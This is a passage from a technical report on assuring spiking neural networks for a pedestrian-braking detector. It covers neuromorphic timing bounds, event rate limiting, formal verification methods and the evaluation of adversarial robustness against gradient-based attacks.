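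Delay also depends on which neurons the software puts on which core. *Mapping Spiking Neural Networks to Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) compared placement methods and found average delays ranging from 21 per cent below a baseline to 14 per cent above it. If the maker changes the placement, earlier timing results no longer apply, even if the weights stay the same.

Loihi has no global clock, but its cores exchange "barrier" messages that keep them synchronized. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) explains that this makes the results deterministic. Time steps can still vary in length, because a free-running chip takes longer on busy ones. Engineers often slow the chip to one step per millisecond, which keeps the timing regular as long as the busiest step fits into a millisecond.

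The analogue neurons in BrainScaleS-2 run continuously and cannot pause for late spikes. In simulations of a new network for linking these chips, *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) found that spike delay was fixed only when there was no congestion. Heavy traffic may therefore delay the correct reading from a synchronised chip, but a continuously running chip may give a wrong reading on time.

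Reserving capacity in advance avoids congestion. In *ChroNoC*, Roshanshah, Modarressi and Safari (2026) designed a 16-core network in which every core has its own time slots in a repeating cycle. The basic cycle takes 64 clock ticks. If the busiest core may have to send 32 spikes per cycle, the cycle lengthens to 64 × 32 = 2,048 ticks, or 20.5 microseconds at 100 MHz, however many neurons fire.

This guarantee depends on each neuron firing at most once per input sample, and the design has been laid out but not manufactured. Reserved slots are also wasted when neurons do not fire. Roshanshah and colleagues reduce this waste in networks that deliberately delay some spikes by several steps, because those spikes can be sent in a later cycle. This cut communication time per step by about 60 per cent on an activity-recognition task and 45 per cent on a digits task, compared with sending every spike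 at once.

A neuron also needs time to gather enough input to fire. daCunha, Pena and Turqueti (2026), in *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping*, derive a worst case for a neuron that gains *w* units every *T* milliseconds, loses one unit every *T*_leak milliseconds and fires at θ units:

t_worst = (θ + w) · T / (w − T/T_leak)

With θ = 5, w = 2, T = 1 and T_leak = 4, the neuron fires within 4 milliseconds. This bound assumes that the input strength is known. As w falls towards T/T_leak, the time to fire grows without limit, so detection can be late for a pedestrian who triggers few events, however fast the chip is.

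To allow for the hardware, daCunha and colleagues add the largest timing error they observed on an ordinary computer or a microcontroller. Larger errors could still occur, especially on a computer whose operating system does not guarantee timing.

Published delays may also leave out parts of the system. Lísková and colleagues report a delay of 3 milliseconds for their sign-language network, calculated as three steps of one millisecond. But the network counts output spikes over 35 steps before it chooses a letter, and the software that finds the hand takes another 68 milliseconds on a laptop.

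### Calculating the worst case

In the braking example, the detector has 160 milliseconds for eight readings, one every 20 milliseconds. If each reading covers 20 time steps of one millisecond, every step has to finish within its millisecond. The maker can bound the duration of a step as follows:

T_step = (E + S · k) / L + E_max · F / U + t_sync

The first term is the time the shared link needs to carry all messages. *E* is the number of camera events in the step, *S* is the number of neurons that could fire, *k* is the number of cores that receive each spike, and *L* is the link's capacity. The second term is the time the busiest core needs to process its camera events. *E*_max is the number of events it receives, *F* is the fan-out (the number of neurons each event reaches), and *U* is the number of neuron updates the core can make per second. Synchronisation takes *t*_sync.

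Suppose 16 cores each process one sixteenth of the image, while other cores run the later layers and always finish sooner. The network has 10,000 neurons, each of which fires at most once per step and sends its spike to four cores. The camera produces at most 66 million events a second, or 66,000 per step, and each event reaches 100 neurons. The link carries 100 million messages a second, a core makes a billion updates a second, and synchronisation takes 0.05 milliseconds.

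| Scene | Events per step | Events at busiest core | Link | Busiest core | Bound on step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street | 4,800 | 300 | 0.45 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.53 ms |
| Maximum rate, spread evenly | 66,000 | 4,125 | 1.06 ms | 0.41 ms | 1.52 ms |
| Flickering lamp in one region | 33,000 | 33,000 | 0.73 ms | 3.30 ms | 4.08 ms |
| Limit of 2,000 events per region | 32,000 | 2,000 | 0.72 ms | 0.20 ms | 0.97 ms |

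The lamp produces half as many events as the evenly spread maximum, but they take more than twice as long to process because one core has to handle them all. A test that only raises the total event rate would miss this. If the lamp keeps flickering, the eight readings could take 653 milliseconds instead of 160.

The bound is conservative because it adds the two main terms, even though a core can start work while messages are still arriving. It is only as accurate as its inputs, so the link capacity should come from measurements. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* gives a measured 185 million transfers a second for links between first-generation chips, but its figure of 800 million for Loihi 2 comes from circuit simulations. The maker should also time the busiest scenes on a real chip. If any step takes longer than the bound, the calculation is incomplete.

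Slow neuron circuits can protect a link from overload. *Scalable NoC-based Neuromorphic Hardware Learning and Inference* (2018) raised the firing rate in a simulated chip to 87.6 per cent, and congestion remained rare because each physical neuron could send at most one spike every 260 clock cycles. A camera's output is not limited in this way, so the chip needs a rate limiter at its input.

### What a rate limiter discards

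With a limit of 2,000 events per region in each step, the example chip always finishes in time. When events arrive at the camera's maximum rate and are spread evenly, the limiter discards 52 per cent of them. When the lamp flickers, the limiter discards 94 per cent of the events in the lamp's region. If it chooses which events to discard at random, it also discards about 94 per cent of those triggered by a pedestrian in front of the lamp. If it keeps the first 2,000 events in each step, a flash from the lamp can use up the whole allowance before the pedestrian triggers any.

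A single limit for the whole image would be worse, because the lamp could also crowd out a pedestrian on the other side of the road. Limits per region confine the loss, but a detection that would have been late without them may now be missed. The maker therefore has to include the limiter in the reference model and repeat the R1 tests with it active.

To meet R4, the limiter should count the events it discards and trigger the fallback when the losses exceed what the R1 tests covered. Otherwise, the chip would keep delivering readings on time based on 6 per cent of the events around the lamp.

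## Proving safety properties of a spiking network

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, so a detector that passes 3,000 staged approaches could still fail on the next one. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined set. The engineer describes the set of inputs, a model of the network and a condition on its output, then shows that no input in the set violates the condition. In the braking example, the engineer might prove that the detector's reading of one recorded clip stays positive if any two camera events go missing.

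A program called a solver usually does this by searching for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the condition. If it finds one, the engineer can replay that input and watch the failure. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for the whole set. If it runs out of time, the engineer does not know whether the property holds.

Nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian, so proofs for perception cover small changes to one recorded input at a time. Researchers call this certified robustness. Controllers with a few numerical inputs, such as speed and distance, are easier to verify because the engineer can specify their whole operating range.

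### Why time steps and thresholds are costly

Conventional networks usually use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one, so a solver has to consider two cases for each unit. A spiking neuron either fires or stays silent at every time step, so the solver has to consider two cases per neuron per step. In the braking example, 10,000 neurons running for 20 steps produce 200,000 of these two-way splits per reading, compared with 10,000 in a conventional network with as many units. The splits also depend on one another, because the membrane potential carries over from each step to the next.

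Solvers can rule out many combinations of spikes early. If a neuron's potential cannot reach the threshold under any allowed input, the solver can skip every combination in which that neuron spikes. Ruling out combinations is harder when the potential is close to the threshold. If a ReLU's input is uncertain between −0.01 and 0.01, its output is uncertain by only 0.01. If a spiking neuron's potential lies between 0.99 and 1.01 and its threshold is 1, the neuron may send a full spike or nothing, and the analysis of the next layer must cover both cases.

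*SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) presented one of the early solver encodings of spiking networks. It used Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logical conditions combined with arithmetic. Later researchers found that this encoding became too slow for networks of practical size, and most of the methods below try to reduce the number of cases to check.

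### Conversion error and the safe output range

In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) studied spiking controllers converted from conventional networks. Using more time steps usually brings the spiking network closer to the original but takes longer. The researchers looked for the smallest number of steps at which the spiking controller is accurate on average and never leaves the original's output range.

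Their neurons can send spikes of different whole-number sizes. With leak factor β, threshold θ, stored potential *u* and incoming spikes aⱼ, each neuron follows three rules at every step:

v(t) = β · u(t−1) + Σ wⱼ · aⱼ(t) / θ

a(t) = max(0, v(t)), rounded down

u(t) = v(t) − a(t)

If v is 4.6, the neuron sends a spike of size 4 and keeps 0.6. The network's output is the weighted input to the output neuron, averaged over all steps.

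The paper's example shows where conversion error comes from. Two hidden neurons receive 4.6 and 0.5 at every step, and the output adds their spikes. A conventional network would output 5.1, but the spiking network outputs 4, 6, 4, 6, 5 and 5 over six steps, giving running averages of 4, 5, 4.67, 5, 5 and 5. Without a leak, each neuron's total output lags its total input by less than 1, so the average after *T* steps is too low by less than 2/*T*.

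That simple bound fails in deeper networks, where the input to a neuron fluctuates. If a neuron receives +3 and then −3, its average input is zero, so a ReLU would output zero. But a spiking neuron sends a spike of size 3 after the first input, and the second input cannot cancel it, so its average output is 1.5.

To cover every input, Gupta and colleagues translated the rules into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They represented max(0, v) by a variable *x* and a yes-or-no variable *q*, with a large constant *M*:

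x ≥ v,  x ≥ 0,  x ≤ v + M · q,  x ≤ M · (1 − q)

If q = 0, these force x = v. If q = 1, they force x = 0. For v = 4.6, only q = 0 is possible, because q = 1 would require *x* to be at least 4.6 and at most 0. Two more inequalities round *x* down to the whole number *a*, using a tiny constant ε:

a ≤ x,  a + 1 ≥ x + ε

The full program repeats these inequalities for every neuron and time step. Gupta and colleagues then added the condition that the output lies outside the safe range and gave the program to the commercial solver Gurobi. If no values satisfy all the inequalities, the output can never leave the range.

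An assessor should check the two constants. If ε is 0.000001 and *x* is 4.9999999, *a* can be neither 4 nor 5, so the program leaves out an input that the real network accepts, and the proof does not cover it. Setting ε to 0 avoids this but allows an *x* of exactly 5 to round down to 4. The paper describes both constants as infinite, so the assessor would have to find their actual values in the code.

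### Searching for a safe number of steps

The search starts at one time step and stops at the largest number that fits into the control period. For each number of time steps, Gupta and colleagues measured the mean squared error against the original network on 5,000 random inputs. If the error met the target, they ran a quick check for violations on 500 random inputs, and called the solver only if they found none.

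The introductory example is a controller for a double pendulum, with two outputs and an error target of 0.4. At two steps the errors were 0.54 and 0.14, so the controller missed the target. At three steps they were 0.36 and 0.07, which met the target, but the controller could still leave its safe range. At four steps it was both accurate enough and safe, but an engineer who relied on average error alone would have chosen three.

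The full test covered five controllers, with stricter error targets.

| Controller | Hidden layers | Error target | Step counts checked for safety | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 1 | 0.15 | 10 | Safe | 0.07 s |
| Double pendulum | 2 | 0.10 | 6 | Safe | 3.7 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.05 | 4 to 20 | Unsafe at all | 0.19 to 9,963 s |
| Cruise control | 3 | 0.002 | 3 to 5 | Unsafe at all | 425 to 7,902 s |
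| Cruise control | 5 | 0.001 | 3 to 5 | Unsafe at all | 1,019 to 23,919 s |

The 500 random inputs were enough to expose all three failing controllers, so it makes sense to run quick simulations before attempting any proof. The long run times come from the next stage, in which the solver determined how far outside the range each failing controller could go. This procedure, called "bound tightening", starts with a wider limit, uses the solver to try to prove it, and narrows the limit until it is within 0.001 of a value that the solver could not prove.

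The single pendulum's output should stay at or below −0.543.

| Time steps | Mean squared error | Highest output after tightening | Overshoot | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0414 | −0.295 | 0.248 | 0.19 s |
| 7 | 0.0069 | −0.485 | 0.058 | 1.7 s |
| 8 | 0.0083 | −0.425 | 0.118 | 2.2 s |
| 10 | 0.0070 | −0.501 | 0.042 | 68 s |
| 17 | 0.0014 | −0.491 | 0.052 | 4,298 s |
| 20 | 0.0010 | −0.510 | 0.032 | 9,963 s |

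The average error fell by four fifths between 10 and 17 steps, but the overshoot grew slightly. Some of that growth may be an artefact, because the search kept the looser limit whenever the solver timed out. Even so, a proof for one step count does not apply to the next. The run time roughly doubled with each added step between 4 and 17 steps, for a network with only 50 hidden neurons.

The search tries at most five wider limits, and as printed it continues even if the solver has proved none of them. An assessor should therefore ask for the solver's proof of the final limit.

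### What the range proof leaves open

Gupta and colleagues derived each safe range from a single control step, in which the controller reads the sensors once and issues one command. They did not model how the pendulum or car then moves or what the controller reads next, and they leave this closed loop to future work. A controller can stay within its range at every step and still cause an accident. If a cruise controller brakes 0.1 m/s² too gently for five seconds, the car travels 1.25 metres further than it should.

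A range also does not specify which output goes with which input. A controller that brakes gently when it should brake hard, and vice versa, could pass the same proof.

Leaving the range is not always dangerous, because the limits come from the original network and not from what the vehicle can tolerate. At five time steps, the spiking version of the smaller cruise controller could reach −0.664, while the original stayed at or below −0.732. Whether that difference matters depends on the distance to the car in front. A maker could instead take the limit from the hazard analysis, prove that the original network stays within it by some margin, and show that the conversion error is smaller than that margin.

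The proof also assumes that every membrane potential starts at zero. If the controller runs without a reset between commands, the engineer has to let the starting potentials vary over all their possible values, which enlarges the search. Gupta and colleagues also assumed a time step length, such as 20 milliseconds for cruise control. The maker should use the actual chip's worst-case step time, which may allow fewer steps.

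### Fewer cases through spike timing

Input coding affects how many cases a proof must cover. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) uses a time-to-first-spike code, in which each pixel sends one spike and the first output neuron to fire gives the answer. A disturbance to the input changes when these spikes occur, whereas in a rate code it adds or removes spikes.

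A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 inputs. Over 256 time steps, a rate code has 200,704 possible spike positions, so there are about 20 billion ways to change two of them. If each input instead has one spike, and the spikes may move by a total of two steps, there are at most about 1.2 million possibilities, and this number hardly depends on how many steps the network runs.

Verification with Z3 was clearly faster with spike-time coding than with rate coding, but still slow, even for networks of only 20 hidden neurons and five time steps. On images of clothing, Z3 left 13 of 14 rate-coded cases unresolved after 150,000 seconds, or almost 42 hours. With spike-time coding, it resolved all 14, taking about four hours on average to prove an image robust. The comparison is not exact because each coding scheme needs its own trained network.

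Seong and colleagues then stopped using the solver and ran the network on every allowed input, which took under 0.2 seconds per image for the same 20-neuron networks. Exhaustive checking is a complete proof if the set of inputs is finite. On a chip with repeatable results, an engineer could run the check on the chip itself, which would remove any doubt about whether the chip matches the model.

With 512 hidden neurons and 256 steps, checking a total shift of one step took 5 seconds per digit image, and checking a total of two took 29 minutes. The algorithm as published generates only shifts that add up to exactly the chosen total, so the engineer has to run it separately for one and two. A total of three would probably take five to eleven days per image, since it allows a few hundred times as many combinations as a total of two.

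The disturbances checked by enumeration are tiny. Moving one spike by two steps out of 256 corresponds to changing one pixel's brightness by less than 1 per cent. Rain or a flickering lamp changes thousands of camera events at once, far more than enumeration can cover.

### Sigma-delta networks

Sigma-delta networks are closely related to spiking networks. Their units send only the change in their output since the last frame, and the receiving unit adds up the changes. This reduces computation on video, where consecutive frames are similar. In *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks using Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Das, Banerjee and Mohalik (2025) presented what they believe is the first formal verification method for sigma-delta networks. Das's related dissertation, *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* (2025), describes the experiments in detail.

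The property requires the network's answer, a majority vote over all frames, to stay the same when changes to the input are within three limits: how many frames change, how many values change in each of those frames, and how far each value moves. This property suits a camera that drops frames or has a few bad pixels. Das tested ten sequences of handwritten digits for each setting and gave Z3 an hour for each.

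When the disturbance blanked 20 per cent of the frames, the solver proved all ten 32-frame sequences robust, taking about nine minutes for each. When it blanked 30 per cent, eight of the ten timed out. When the disturbance could instead change individual pixels by limited amounts, every test on 16 or 32 frames timed out.

Das rounded the number of disturbed frames to a whole number, and 10 per cent of a four-frame sequence rounds to zero. The ten "robust" results for that setting therefore appear to show only that the network gives the same output when its input is unchanged.

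A formula that speeds up the solver limits the sum inside each unit, but as printed it is correct only for non-negative weights. For one input between 0 and 1 with a weight of −1, the true sum lies between −1 and 0, but the formula requires it to be at least 0 and at most −1. No number meets both conditions, so a solver that used them would never find a counterexample and would report any network as robust. The code may well use a correct version, because the verdicts with and without the formula matched wherever neither run timed out. But an assessor should always test a verification tool on a network with a known failure, to confirm that the tool can find it.

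### Networks that fire at random

Some spiking networks fire at random, either by design or because of noise in analogue circuits. A useful property for these networks is probabilistic, for example that a circuit choosing between two actions settles on one within 100 steps at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Probabilistic model checking maps every state the network can reach and the probability of each transition, then calculates the probability of such an outcome without the sampling error of repeated simulation.

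*Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) applied this to two neurons that inhibit each other. The model checker PRISM took 165 milliseconds to prove that one of them never fires again after the first 100 steps.

Verification gets harder as neurons are added because their numbers of states multiply. In one example from *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026), a neuron has 242 possible states, so four of them have 3.4 billion combinations. Zandian Jazi and colleagues reduce this number by rounding the weights. They convert weights between −100 and 100 to whole numbers between −*W* and *W*, then scale down the threshold in proportion and round it up. With *W* = 3, each neuron has 14 states, and four neurons have 38,416 combinations.

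The practical saving is smaller because a network never reaches most of its theoretical states. In a chain of four neurons without refractory periods (pauses after a spike), rounding cut the reachable states from 6,917 to 88, a factor of 79. Rounding still made it possible to check a five-neuron network with refractory periods, which exhausted the 2-gigabyte memory limit in its exact form but had only 98 states after rounding. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that their method can handle networks of roughly 5 to 10 neurons, depending on how the neurons are connected.

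Rounding can also change the neuron's behaviour. With *W* = 3, a weight of 80 becomes 2 while a threshold of 80 becomes 3, so an input that should trigger a spike no longer does. Conversely, two weights of 50 become 2 each while a threshold of 120 becomes 4, so the two inputs together trigger a spike even though their original weights sum to only 100.

Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such disagreements occur only when the weighted input is close to the threshold. For a neuron with *m* inputs and a largest weight of w_max, the half-width of this uncertain zone is

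w_max · m / (2W)

with an additional w_max/W on the firing side. For w_max = 100, *W* = 3 and a threshold of 100, the limits are as follows.

| Inputs | Half-width | Firing uncertain when the input sum is between | Possible input sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 67 and 167 | −200 to 200 |
| 100 | 1,667 | −1,567 and 1,800 | −10,000 to 10,000 |

The rounded neuron is still informative with two inputs, but with 100, most sums that occur in practice fall into the uncertain zone. We can then infer little about the real network from a proof about the rounded one. Reducing the half-width to 33 again would require *W* = 150, which is finer than the original whole-number weights, so rounding would no longer save anything.

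The formula assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. The maker knows the weights, so it could add up the actual errors to get a tighter limit. For 100 evenly spread weights, that limit would be around 420, still four times the threshold. The theorem also covers only a single time step, and a wrong spike can cause further disagreements later.

The method therefore suits small circuits with few connections per neuron, such as one that chooses between two commands. It cannot cover the detector in the braking example.

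### Bounds instead of exact answers

Bound propagation handles much larger networks because it does not follow each case separately. It calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron's potential and passes these limits through the network. If the correct answer's lower limit stays above every other answer's upper limit, no allowed input can change the result. If the limits overlap, the network may still be safe, but the method cannot prove it.

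In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted two such methods to spiking networks. S-IBP passes simple intervals forward from the input. S-CROWN works backwards from the output and bounds each firing decision between two straight lines, which preserves some of the relationship between a neuron's potential and its spike. S-CROWN gives tighter limits than S-IBP but takes more computation.

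The neuron from the first worked example shows how S-IBP loses precision. It has a leak factor of 0.8, a threshold of 1, and weights of 0.5 for input A and 0.4 for input B. Suppose A spikes at step 1 and may or may not spike at step 3, and B spikes at steps 4 and 5.

| Step | True potential if A is silent at step 3 | True potential if A spikes at step 3 | S-IBP limits | S-IBP verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
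| 3 | 0.320 | 0.820 | 0.320 to 0.820 | silent |
| 4 | 0.656 | 1.056, fires | 0.656 to 1.056 | uncertain |
| 5 | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.400 to 1.200 | uncertain |

The neuron never fires at step 5 in either case. S-IBP cannot prove this because, after an uncertain spike, it allows any leftover potential from 0 up to the threshold. Every uncertain spike widens the limits in the next layer and at the next step, so the limits tend to be too wide to prove anything by the end of a long run.

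Liang and colleagues used the bounds mainly for training, adjusting the weights to improve the worst case within the limits. Their convolutional networks had more than 15,000 neurons and ran for 10 time steps. For training, they calculated bounds over only three steps because longer runs loosened the bounds too much. Each round of training then took 7.7 times as long as normal, and would have taken 12.9 times as long with five steps.

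The resulting networks have no general robustness certificate. For event-camera input, Liang and colleagues pick the positions where a spike may appear or vanish. A recording of 34 × 34 pixels with two event types and 10 steps has 23,120 positions, and at a setting of 0.5 per cent they pick 116. The calculated bounds cover changes only at those positions, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness against every choice of 116. For ordinary images, the network draws its input spikes at random, so any spike pattern is possible and no guarantee holds. Liang and colleagues used attacks to measure the benefit of the training, but attacks that reveal some failures cannot prove that none remain.

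A fixed rule for turning images into spikes would avoid the random patterns. A maker could cover every choice of positions by assuming that the changes always hit a neuron's largest weights, but with 116 changes the bounds would probably be very loose.

Bounds can also cover manufacturing variation. Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues modelled this variation in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*. They studied analogue ReLU circuits, which do not spike, and let each neuron's output deviate by a fixed percentage. For a digit-recognition network, calculating the range of possible outputs took less than a second, while simulating random variation in the circuits took about 45 hours. The calculated range contained at least 99.9 per cent of the simulated outputs.

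That guarantee assumes that no neuron deviates by more than the limit used in this test, three standard deviations. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, about 24 per cent of chips with 100 neurons would have at least one neuron outside that limit. Many of those chips would still work, but the proof would not apply to them. For a mixed-signal spiking chip, the thresholds would also make the bounds much looser.

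### How conventional networks compare

Safety proofs are far more advanced for conventional networks than for spiking ones. In 2017, researchers proved safety properties of the networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system that Goodloe uses as an example. Each of these networks has 300 ReLUs. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN, which Das describes as fast and scalable, combine bound propagation with a search that splits uncertain cases. They have verified image networks with millions of parameters, though typically only for small changes to individual images.

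| Method | Example from the experiments | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program (Gupta and colleagues) | 50 hidden neurons, 6 steps | Output range, one control step | 3.7 s |
| SMT with spike-time coding (Seong and colleagues) | 20 hidden neurons, 5 steps | Spikes shift by one step in total | about 4 to 5 hours per robust image |
| Enumeration (Seong and colleagues) | 512 hidden neurons, 256 steps | Spikes shift by two steps in total | 29 minutes per image |
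| SMT for sigma-delta networks (Das) | 32 frames | A fifth of the frames blanked | 9 minutes per sequence |
| Probabilistic model checking (Zandian Jazi and colleagues) | 5 neurons with branching connections | Probability of a behaviour | not reported |
| Bound propagation (Liang and colleagues) | over 15,000 neurons, bounds over 3 steps | Changes at chosen positions | 7.7 times normal training time |

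Part of the gap exists because researchers have put less effort into spiking networks, and better tools could close that part. The rest comes from the firing threshold and the repeated time steps, which better tools would not remove. A maker can make proofs easier by designing the network with few time steps, a reset before each reading, a fixed input code and few connections per neuron. The proof should use the chip's rounded weights, because a property proved for a network with precise weights may fail after rounding (*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*).

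Even with those choices, proving the 10,000-neuron detector safe would not be feasible in the braking example. The maker can still prove properties of the parts around it. The brake controller's three-out-of-eight rule has only 256 possible input patterns, so a program can check them all in an instant and prove that two false readings among the last eight never trigger the brake. The maker can prove in the same way that the rate limiter never passes more than 2,000 events per region in one step. For the detector itself, exhaustive checks around selected recordings can rule out failures from one or two changed events, but evidence about larger disturbances has to come from tests.

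## Testing robustness to disturbed inputs and attacks

Rain, flickering lamps and faulty pixels can all disturb the braking detector's input. Someone might also alter the scene on purpose or interfere with the chip. Each of these needs a different kind of test.

Tests of natural disturbance estimate a failure rate for the conditions tested. Worst-case tests search for the most harmful small change to an input. The search can miss harmful changes that a better one would find, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness. Tampering tests show whether a particular protection stops a particular intrusion.

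Random noise is a poor substitute for a worst-case search. For example, a neuron might have 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input might change by 0.03. Changes with random signs mostly cancel out and typically shift the neuron's potential by about 0.03, whereas changes that match the signs of the weights shift it by 0.3.

### Natural disturbance

Requirements R3 to R5 cover silence, floods of events and flickering lamps. The maker also has to test faulty pixels, which can be dead and send nothing or "hot" and fire constantly. If 0.1 per cent of the pixels on a 640 × 480 sensor are hot (307 pixels) and each sends 1,000 events a second, they add about 300 events to every one-millisecond step. That is 6 per cent more than an ordinary street produces across the whole image, but it doubles the load of a single region if the hot pixels are all clustered in one of the 16,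 so the test needs both scattered and clustered faults.

Engineers can isolate the effect of rain by adding recorded rain events to clean clips and comparing the detector's readings with and without them. This method doesn't capture how water on the windscreen changes the events the pedestrian generates, so some test approaches have to take place in real rain.

Published flight tests can provide evidence of robustness for only part of a neuromorphic system. *A System-Level Review of Bio-Inspired Technologies for Next-Generation UAVs* describes a drone that flew with an event camera and a spiking network on Intel's Loihi. In the tests under different lighting, the spiking network estimated the drone's motion but a hand-tuned conventional controller steered it, so those tests support the robustness of the vision network but not of the complete spiking system.

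### Why a failed attack proves little

Most worst-case tests assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how the error depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. Auto-PGD (APGD) also adjusts the step size. A common limit is 8/255, a change of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, which people barely notice.

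The missing gradient that complicates training also makes these attacks harder. If a neuron's potential is 0.95 and its threshold is 1, an increase of 0.05 makes it fire, but the gradient at 0.95 is zero, so it doesn't show the attacker how close the neuron is to firing. Attackers therefore use a surrogate gradient too, and many evaluations reused the one from training. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, warn that this can make a network seem more robust than it is.

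Measurements by Schmolli and colleagues show how much the choice of surrogate matters. One network classified 89.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Under FGSM with a surrogate that treats each neuron as passing its input straight through, accuracy fell only to 88.8 per cent, so the network looked almost immune. Accuracy fell to 54.8 per cent with the surrogate used in training, and to 50.4 per cent with the most effective of 19 options. When they counted an image as lost if any of the 19 succeeded, accuracy was 41.1 per cent.

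### Accuracy under a stronger attack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, improved both the gradient and the search. A narrow surrogate resembles the true threshold closely but is almost zero for most neurons. A wide one reaches more neurons but describes a different network. Their method sets the sharpness α separately for each neuron, time step and input:

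α = ω / (M + γ · D)

M is a running average of the distance between the potential and the threshold, and D measures how much that distance varies during the attack. The constant ω controls how far the gradient may fade, and γ adds a margin. For the arctangent surrogate and a typical setting, ω is about 3.1. If the distance doesn't vary, a neuron that averages 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and one that averages 1 gets 3.1.

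The search method, SA-PGD, accounts for the direction of earlier steps and takes smaller steps where the gradient fluctuates. It also limits how much each pixel can change per step, so that one bad gradient estimate cannot misdirect the search.

Wang and colleagues tested networks on small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and on event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR10-DVS). They used four methods to train all the networks to resist attacks of up to 8/255. Adversarial training (AT) includes attacked images in the training set. RAT adds a limit on how much each layer can amplify a change, and SR adds a penalty that makes the gradients sparse. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

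They report attack success rates without defining them. For CIFAR10-DVS, all the rates are multiples of 0.1 per cent, which is consistent with counting over a full test set of 1,000 recordings, including those the network misclassified even without an attack. If so, accuracy under attack is 100 per cent minus the success rate. The older attack below is APGD with the training surrogate, and both attacks ran for 100 steps.

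| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Older attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 78.7% | 24.6% | 11.6% |
| | RAT | 80.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| | AT + SR | 77.9% | 39.2% | 23.0% |
| | TRADES | 81.1% | 33.7% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 51.9% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| | RAT | 55.4% | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| | AT + SR | 52.1% | 17.2% | 12.3% |
| | TRADES | 57.1% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | AT | 79.7% | 63.9% | 50.9% |
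| | RAT | 82.5% | 64.8% | 55.4% |
| | AT + SR | 79.4% | 63.7% | 56.4% |
| | TRADES | 76.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack cut the remaining accuracy by 39 to 54 per cent. The ranking of the four training methods did not change, so older results on such images may still help to choose between defences, although they overstate how well each one works.

An evaluator who tries several sharpness settings for the surrogate gradient would avoid most of the error in measured robustness. On the CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training, SA-PGD reduced accuracy to 24.9 per cent with the training surrogate, 16.0 per cent with an arctangent surrogate at one well-chosen fixed sharpness, and 11.6 per cent when the sharpness was adapted to each neuron.

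The most misleading result came from a network whose neurons do not reset. An earlier attack designed for ordinary spiking neurons left it with 55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the new attack left it with 1.4 per cent. However, the earlier attack did slightly better when the network turned images into random spikes. A sound evaluation therefore runs several attacks and counts a failure if any of them succeeds.

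A sound robustness test also runs its attacks for enough steps. According to the 2026 supplement to *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, the paper's new attack only began to level off at around 1,000 steps, whereas many studies stop at 10 to 50. Running 100 steps on 256 images took 15.4 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, 1,000 steps on 10,000 images would take about an hour and 40 minutes, so computing time is a weak reason to stop early.

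### How well current defences work

In *Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off of SNNs by Robust Temporal Self-Ensemble* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues treat each time step as a small network and average the answers. Their training method, RTE, makes each step harder to fool and tries to keep an input that fools one step from fooling the others. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. The limit was 8/255, or 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

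| Data | AT + SR, clean | AT + SR, attacked | RTE + SR, clean | RTE + SR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.7% | 48.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 41.2% | 80.9% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 18.6% | 58.1% | 20.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.1% | 17.2% | 48.8% | 20.2% |

RTE mainly improves clean accuracy without giving up robustness. The accuracy figures under attack are probably too high, because they come from 50-step attacks without the adaptive surrogate. If RTE + SR lost the same share of its CIFAR-10 accuracy as AT + SR did under the stronger attack, about 24 per cent would remain.

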